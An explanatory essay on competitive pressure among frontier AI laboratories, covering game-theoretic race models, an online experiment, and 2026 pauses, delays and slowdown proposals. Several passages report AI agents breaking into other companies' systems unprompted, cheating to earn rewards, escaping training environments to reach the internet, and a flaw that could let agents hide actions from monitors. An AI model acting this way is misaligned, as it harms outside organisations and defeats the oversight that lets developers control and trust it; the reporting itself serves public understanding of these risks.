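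In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that danger is enough to restrain two companies. Each company continually chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable model gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

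In the simplest version, the disaster has the same chance λ per unit of time whenever the best model is ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g) × α, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each company expects of the other.
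- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

Suppose a racing company progresses at speed 1 and a pacing company at the slower speed g. Each company's profit growth rises by α for each unit of its own progress and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. If both race instead of pacing, each company's profit growth rises by (1 − g) × (α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g) × α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, each company gains 0.5 when both race, but a company that slows down alone gives up 1.

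Fudenberg and Koh use these values in an example where the risk rises with distance from safety and is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9. When two companies are level, each gets 0.400, measured against its starting profit, if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A company that is slightly ahead gets 0.340 if it slows down alone, so it would rather race if its rival won't stop racing. Both would be better off pacing, but each would need to believe that the other would pace too.

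In the pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader waits for the follower unless safety research is so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting, in which case it keeps racing. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. By the same logic, a company that may soon run out of money is unlikely to hold back.

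Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only after a delay, a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can break down once the delay is long enough. Companies in this model can punish a broken promise, unlike those in Armstrong's, which explains why the two results on information appear to contradict each other. Publishing benchmark scores may intensify a race without an agreement, but the same openness may be necessary if companies want to slow down together.

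The modelled companies care only about profit, however. At the lowest levels of risk, both are better off racing, so from their point of view the lack of pacing isn't a failure to cooperate. The public could still find the risk unacceptable, because it would suffer losses that don't appear in either company's accounts.

### How much of the rush comes from the prize?

A laboratory may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the danger it imposes on them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three.

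Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. For a racing laboratory, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. If a common rule set one speed for all three laboratories, the hurdle would be much lower, equal to r alone.

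With Gan's numbers, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A laboratory that starts a year ahead of a rival then has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, which would apply even under a common rule.
- 0.50 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates.
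- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, a laboratory would accept a month's delay if it improved safety by at least 0.25 percent, but a laboratory racing its rivals would require an improvement 33 times as large.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
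| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger is more willing to take risks for the prize.

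Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap over the two orders, down from 65 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed behaviour. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than a general estimate.

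The common rule also looks better in the model than it might in practice. The model assumes that laboratories care about how much they will be worth at the end of the period, so a four-year delay reduces that value by little more than a modest discount. It also leaves out patients who would have benefited from a faster medical discovery.

One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule for all three. If it cuts its research to the level the rule sets, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

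Gan applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. If the Accord persuaded every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, in the model they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule. The model doesn't cover whether the Accord's audits would lead to any such increase in safety research.

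A common rule is also an agreement among competitors, so it raises a problem under competition law. Gan argues for distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output. The model does not include prices or customer demand, so Gan does not claim that it proves an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. If laboratories delayed publication or kept some research private, some of the race would return. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of human control over AI, so the model also leaves out the danger that someone might use the published findings to cause harm.

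### An experiment on falling behind

It is hard to observe whether real people behave like this, so Fernández Domingos and Han had paid volunteers play a race game online (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. Each played as one of two competing technology companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

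| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival is Safe | Payoff if the rival is Unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The player who had made more progress by the end won a prize of 100 units (£2), and tied players split it. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

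Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 with the 10 percent maximum, but only 7 with the 90 percent maximum. Even with the 90 percent maximum, however, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who did so could expect about 99 units, because that single move would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

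From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support either of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance: that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

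They then looked for other patterns and found that if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player one step further ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This supports the study's title only weakly, because the result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and failed it when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead took slightly more risk.

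The rival's last move was a better predictor. After choosing Safe, a player had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start.

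The experiment can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a competitor. It also differs greatly from a company's decision to release a model. The players risked a few pounds of their own winnings, while an AI company could harm people outside the race and has employees, customers and lawyers who may object. At most, the results suggest that one player's risk-taking can encourage another's.

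### Why competition might make laboratories more careful

In Armstrong's model, safety only slows a team down. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks may find that it also attracts customers. To include this, let each unit of safety add v to the team's score, so that its net cost falls from 1 to 1 − v. Repeating the calculation for two teams, the leader can now afford a safety level of

Δ / (e × (1 − v)).

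With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.6, the leading laboratory can maintain a safety level of 0.5 if customers don't care about safety (v = 0), and complete safety if v is one half. If v is 1 or more, safety doesn't put a company at a disadvantage in the race, and companies may compete to offer it. Customers will pay for safety they notice, such as a model not leaking their data or deleting their files, but less readily for the safety of outsiders.

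Liability could fill part of that gap. If each laboratory had to pay for all the danger it created, it would have something like the incentives in Gan's second case, where the risk was 33 percent instead of 75. But a company can't pay for a disaster that destroys it, so liability works best for accidents that are serious enough to sue over and small enough for the company to survive.

Reputation affects leaders and followers differently. A leader with billions in yearly revenue could lose much of it after one bad accident. A follower that is running out of money may prefer to risk one, since it will fail anyway if it stays behind. But a follower that can't win on capability can use a reputation for safety to attract customers.

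A large lead doesn't guarantee care either. In Armstrong's model, the leader uses its whole advantage to reduce the risk of disaster, because it wants nothing else once victory is secure. A real company could use the same advantage to raise profits or extend its lead, or it could grow complacent. Competitors also have a commercial reason to find and publicise flaws in each other's models, and a company with no close rivals would escape some of that scrutiny.

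### What would easier entry change?

The effect of easier entry depends on how close the newcomer gets to the leader. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, only the gap between the first two teams matters. If the leader is a month ahead of its nearest rival, a newcomer ten months behind doesn't affect the leader's precautions. A newcomer two weeks behind would halve the lead, and so halve the precautions the leader can take without falling behind. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic put far more pressure on each other in the summer of 2026 than any start-up did.

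Distant followers may still add danger of their own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can race without adding risk because the leader has already reached the same capabilities and safety research protects both companies equally. But if the leader keeps its safety methods secret, the follower may have a capable AI system without knowing how to control it.

Gan's model covers only newcomers as strong as the existing laboratories. The racing hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Four laboratories would spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk would reach 81 percent. If each new laboratory also brings its own danger, the contest is most intense with three and eases slightly after that. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in every case Gan calculated,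 up to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes a disaster more likely. Beyond a certain market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

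Staying in such a race can be rational for a company. Suppose four companies compete for a prize of 60, with a 40 percent chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100. A company that races expects 0.6 × 60 / 4 − 40 = −31. If it withdraws and the others carry on with the same risk, it expects −40. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the race between the United States and China. The harm from a shared disaster doesn't affect either side's decision, because each expects to suffer it whether or not it races. The argument is weaker if one competitor's withdrawal would make the race noticeably slower or safer.

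According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public competitor. An established laboratory would probably prefer consolidation. But a government that reduced the number of private competitors for the sake of safety would also give the remaining ones more market power, so it would need better evidence than a theoretical model.

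Helping newcomers with money or chips can also increase the risk of disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A subsidy to a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically reduces the risk, but a subsidy to one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, but the government would then be paying for a dominant firm. When the developers are alike, making compute more expensive for all of them reduces the risk only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety.

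Easier entry could also reduce what a leader gains from arriving first, if customers can switch cheaply and followers soon offer similar models. In Gan's model with three laboratories, halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the risk from 75 to 49 percent. If a fourth laboratory also joined, the racing hurdle would still fall from 8.3 to 5.8 percent a month.

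## What have laboratories done when rivals were close?

The leading laboratories have both loosened and tightened their safety practices while rivals were close. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety testers much less time in April 2025, but in September 2026 it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, then delayed its next model that November. Both companies' safety policies take competitors' behaviour into account, so competition does influence them, but it doesn't always lead them to loosen their safety practices.

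| Date | Decision | Competition at the time | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic holds back Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI had the top model | Possible help with biological weapons | About a week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly shortens safety tests | Google had just taken the lead | Faster, automated tests | Less time to find dangers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to match rivals' weaker safeguards in part | Google had just taken the lead | Safeguards achieve less if a rival has none | None unless OpenAI uses the clause |
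| February 2026 | Anthropic loosens its promise to pause | OpenAI had the top model | Pausing alone could leave careless developers in front | A weaker public commitment |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Anthropic was slightly ahead | Stronger controls after a hacking incident | Two weeks of that training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its best models | Google was about to launch Gemini 4 | A model had reached the internet | 11 days |
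| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Google was about to launch Gemini 4 | Unauthorised behaviour | A planned release |
| By September 2026 | Meta delays a Muse model | Meta was at least six months behind | Safety and security | A delay of unknown length |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next training run | Google was releasing Gemini 4 models | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

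### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to test the o3 model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

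The timing fits the claim of pressure, since OpenAI retook the top place on Epoch's index from Google with o3. But OpenAI's explanation could also be true, because automation can speed up a fixed set of tests without making them worse. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

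The day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. One clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

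There is a reasonable argument for the clause that applies to misuse but not to accidents. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of 100 people who want to misuse its model. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 90 switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only ten attacks and may no longer be worth the inconvenience to ordinary customers. But if OpenAI's own agents escape and damage other people's computers, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage. And if several laboratories adopted similar clauses, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

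Anthropic has also revised promises as they came due. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, groups models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities are and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. Anthropic originally promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections, without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. It did give Opus 4 stricter protections than earlier models, so the broken promise concerned preparing for more dangerous future models more than safeguarding Opus 4.

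Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a bigger change. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version requires a pause only if Anthropic also has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* lists new models from three competitors, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in a single week around that time.

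This resembles Armstrong's model, in which a laboratory can put only as much effort into safety as its lead allows. The condition might seldom require a pause, since Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the policy only sets a minimum, and nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had no large lead.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

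Anthropic had delayed a release for safety before. In February 2025 its safety team warned that the nearly finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests without knowing how long they would delay the release. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei said the delay had been painful.

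The first pauses of 2026 followed accidents. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had given them that target. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also paused some of its riskier training.

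In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes learns to earn it by cheating. Both companies named their reinforcement learning as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026), so pausing it was a direct response.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause, OpenAI built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out, and they found several (OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents escaped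 their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these serious flaws before it resumed training.

OpenAI's defences may still have had flaws. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, reported in October that they had found other flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

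On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI lost a planned release but stayed at the frontier, since the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was close to the top of the rankings by the start of December.

Meta's case is less well documented. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he didn't seem to think the whole industry needed to slow down. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model broke into another company during security tests.

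In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. This was the only one of the 2026 pauses and delays that the company responsible said no incident had prompted. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

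Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued, so the delay did not stop all progress towards the next model.

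Meanwhile, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts it third on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points, four behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*.

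### What did the delays cost?

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, 11 days of progress equal about 0.4 points and six weeks about 1.6. New leaders have usually won by less than three points, so six weeks could decide which company has the best model, while 11 days would matter only in a very close contest.

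Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up half the lead. It matters less against Chinese developers, who he estimates are usually six to 12 months behind.

The delay looks smaller given how much Anthropic has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six full weeks would still make about as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The delay gives Anthropic's safety staff useful time but does not return development to its earlier pace.

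Delaying a new model is easier for a company that can still sell its current one, and neither company gave up its current products during these pauses. Amodei wrote that holding back launches had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Anthropic also updated its Mythos and Fable models during the same months. It had acted similarly in the spring when, according to The Next Web, it withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. The public version, Fable 5, had additional safeguards. OpenAI also released new models before and after its pauses.

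### Does Anthropic's example make its rivals safer?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". He means that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let market pressure spread them, not that it should build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the whole industry.

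Hiring is his main example. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers.

Rivals have copied Anthropic in at least two cases. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that neither company has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

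It is harder for a laboratory to get its rivals to hold back. TIME reports that Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei still suspected it was right, but told TIME it was "not totally clear-cut".

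Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to lead on safety, and that its rivals follow it on both capability and safety. He thinks this trade is bad for the public because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

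Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the approach works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz argues from this concession that Anthropic could set an example without pushing the frontier.

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose Anthropic's presence at the front makes everyone hurry and raises the total risk by 25 percent. Its example must then cut that risk by at least a fifth to make up for the increase (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Suppose instead that Anthropic stayed in second place, where it raised the risk by only 10 percent and its example cut the risk by only 15 percent. The total would then be 6.5 percent lower than without Anthropic (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Nobody has measured either effect, so the disagreement rests mostly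 on judgement. Amodei's examples are evidence that rivals imitate Anthropic, but he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic speeds them up.

### Other reasons to stop

A laboratory can pause for commercial reasons that have little to do with concern for the public. Agents that cheat to earn a reward aren't learning the intended task, so continuing to train them can waste computing power. Anthropic's new security measures make its models and research methods harder to steal, which also protects its lead. These benefits make the pauses weaker evidence that a laboratory made a sacrifice, but not weaker evidence that it was being cautious.

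The incidents themselves were probably the main reason for OpenAI's pauses, which came soon afterward and dealt with the incidents' causes. No incident at Anthropic prompted its delay in November, but the summer's events may have influenced that decision too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in its own development convinced him to slow down. He also writes that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

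Legal exposure gave OpenAI another reason not to go on training the same models without repairs. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any of them might complain to a regulator or sue, and OpenAI would have found it harder to defend itself if it had carried on. New legislation was also becoming more likely, since Democrats had won both houses of Congress and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects stricter rules has an incentive to look responsible before legislators write them.

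Staff had pushed in the same direction. In July 2026, employees of several laboratories signed an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei and several co-founders signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Researchers are expensive to replace, and their concerns reportedly contributed to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. At Anthropic, staff pressure is hard to separate from the leadership's views because leaders signed the same letter.

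A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic wanted to raise its valuation. Earlier in 2026, it reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares days before urging the industry to slow down. An analysis from Fudan University reports that outside observers linked Anthropic's safety message to its valuation. Amodei announced the November delay 11 days after the shares began trading. They rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion.

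Investors may have been less impressed by the safety measures than by Amodei's statement, in the same essay, that Anthropic was using Claude to help replace software it had bought from other companies. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. The announcement also came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic had sold its shares. At most, the rise suggests that a six-week delay didn't frighten investors.

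### Would they have been more careful without close rivals?

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's condition about a significant lead both make a company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The pauses show that a laboratory can stop training for 11 days, or postpone a training run for six weeks, and remain at the frontier. None of them lasted long enough to show whether a laboratory could stop for a year and still do so.

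Measuring how much competition changes a laboratory's behaviour would require knowing what the laboratory would have done with a longer lead. OpenAI's history allows a rough comparison. The company reportedly gave testers far more time with GPT-4, which went on to lead for almost a year, than with o3, which it released while Google was ahead. But by the time of o3, OpenAI was also releasing models more often, had more experience and had automated many of its tests, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

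Whether a company is ahead or behind also doesn't predict its later decisions very well. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause while OpenAI had the top model, and delayed its next training run when its own model led the Artificial Analysis index. Those two decisions fit the theory that a lead makes it easier for a company to prioritize safety. But Anthropic was also behind when it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI was slightly behind when it paused training in August 2026.

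Google is another partial comparison. It disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May, and it then released four new models that autumn. It doesn't appear to have announced a training pause like OpenAI's. Google may have been less cautious, or its incident may have been less serious and it could make repairs without pausing training.

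Counting the cases on each side wouldn't settle the question either, because companies announce their pauses, but outsiders usually learn of shortened tests only when somebody talks to a journalist. Evaluators inside the laboratories could collect better evidence by recording how much testing each model was supposed to get, how much it got, and what rivals had just released. If a laboratory planned 30 days of testing for each of ten models, but cut it to 20 only for those that followed a rival's launch, that would reveal more about competitive pressure than another announced pause.

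## Would an agreed slowdown protect the leaders?

A slowdown that bound every company near the frontier would probably keep today's leaders in front and save them money. If it bound only the leader, rivals would catch up. The 2026 proposals leave some doubt about which would happen. Competitors that agree on how fast to develop their products may also break American antitrust law.

### What the proposals would require

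In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people significantly or act coherently on their own. He believes researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

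In November Amodei set out five principles for an American law. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the law would apply only to frontier companies and would do the following:

1. Require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and reports of serious incidents.
2. Require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
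3. Require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

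The wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use that model only for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait later, but Diario TI notes that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published a rival plan that relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role.

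In the summer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. It points out that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even so, the campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. A copy of FINRA could also hurt newcomers. Brokers generally have to join FINRA before they can deal with the public, so a similar body run by the leading AI companies could decide who may compete with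 them, unless an agency could overrule it.

The White House Accord of 29 September is less demanding. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, but it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Each company promised to adopt internal controls, have both an internal team and an outside evaluator check them, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. The Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* it neither sets up a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may also make sense to turn the Accord's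 measures into law as the technology develops. Six large companies could therefore draft rules that their future competitors have to follow.

### Would the companies be forming a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or to keep prices high. Sacks accused the companies of wanting one in September, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains why it would be profitable. The leading companies spend enormous sums on training partly because each fears the others. If they slow down together, they can all spend less without being overtaken.

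Suppose each new generation of models takes a company 180 days and costs it $10 billion, or about $20 billion a year. If an agreed wait stretches each generation to 255 days, the company's annual spending falls to about $14 billion. No member of the agreement loses its place, and customers wait 42 percent longer for each improvement.

Ordinary cartels often fail because their members cheat. The American Conservative compares Amodei's evaluators with the published freight rates that American railway companies once lobbied for, which made secret discounts harder to offer. Evaluators working inside every laboratory would similarly notice if one laboratory broke the agreement. If audits also imposed a fixed cost that newcomers could hardly afford, they would both enforce the leaders' cartel and make it harder for new competitors to enter.

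But a sincere safety agreement would also need inspectors and reduce spending on new capabilities. The difference is what the companies do with the time and money they save. If the company in the example moved its $6 billion a year to safety research, its shareholders would gain nothing directly from the slowdown. Evaluators could check whether it had moved the money.

The financial motive also fits some companies better than others. The American Conservative reports that OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, whereas *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row.

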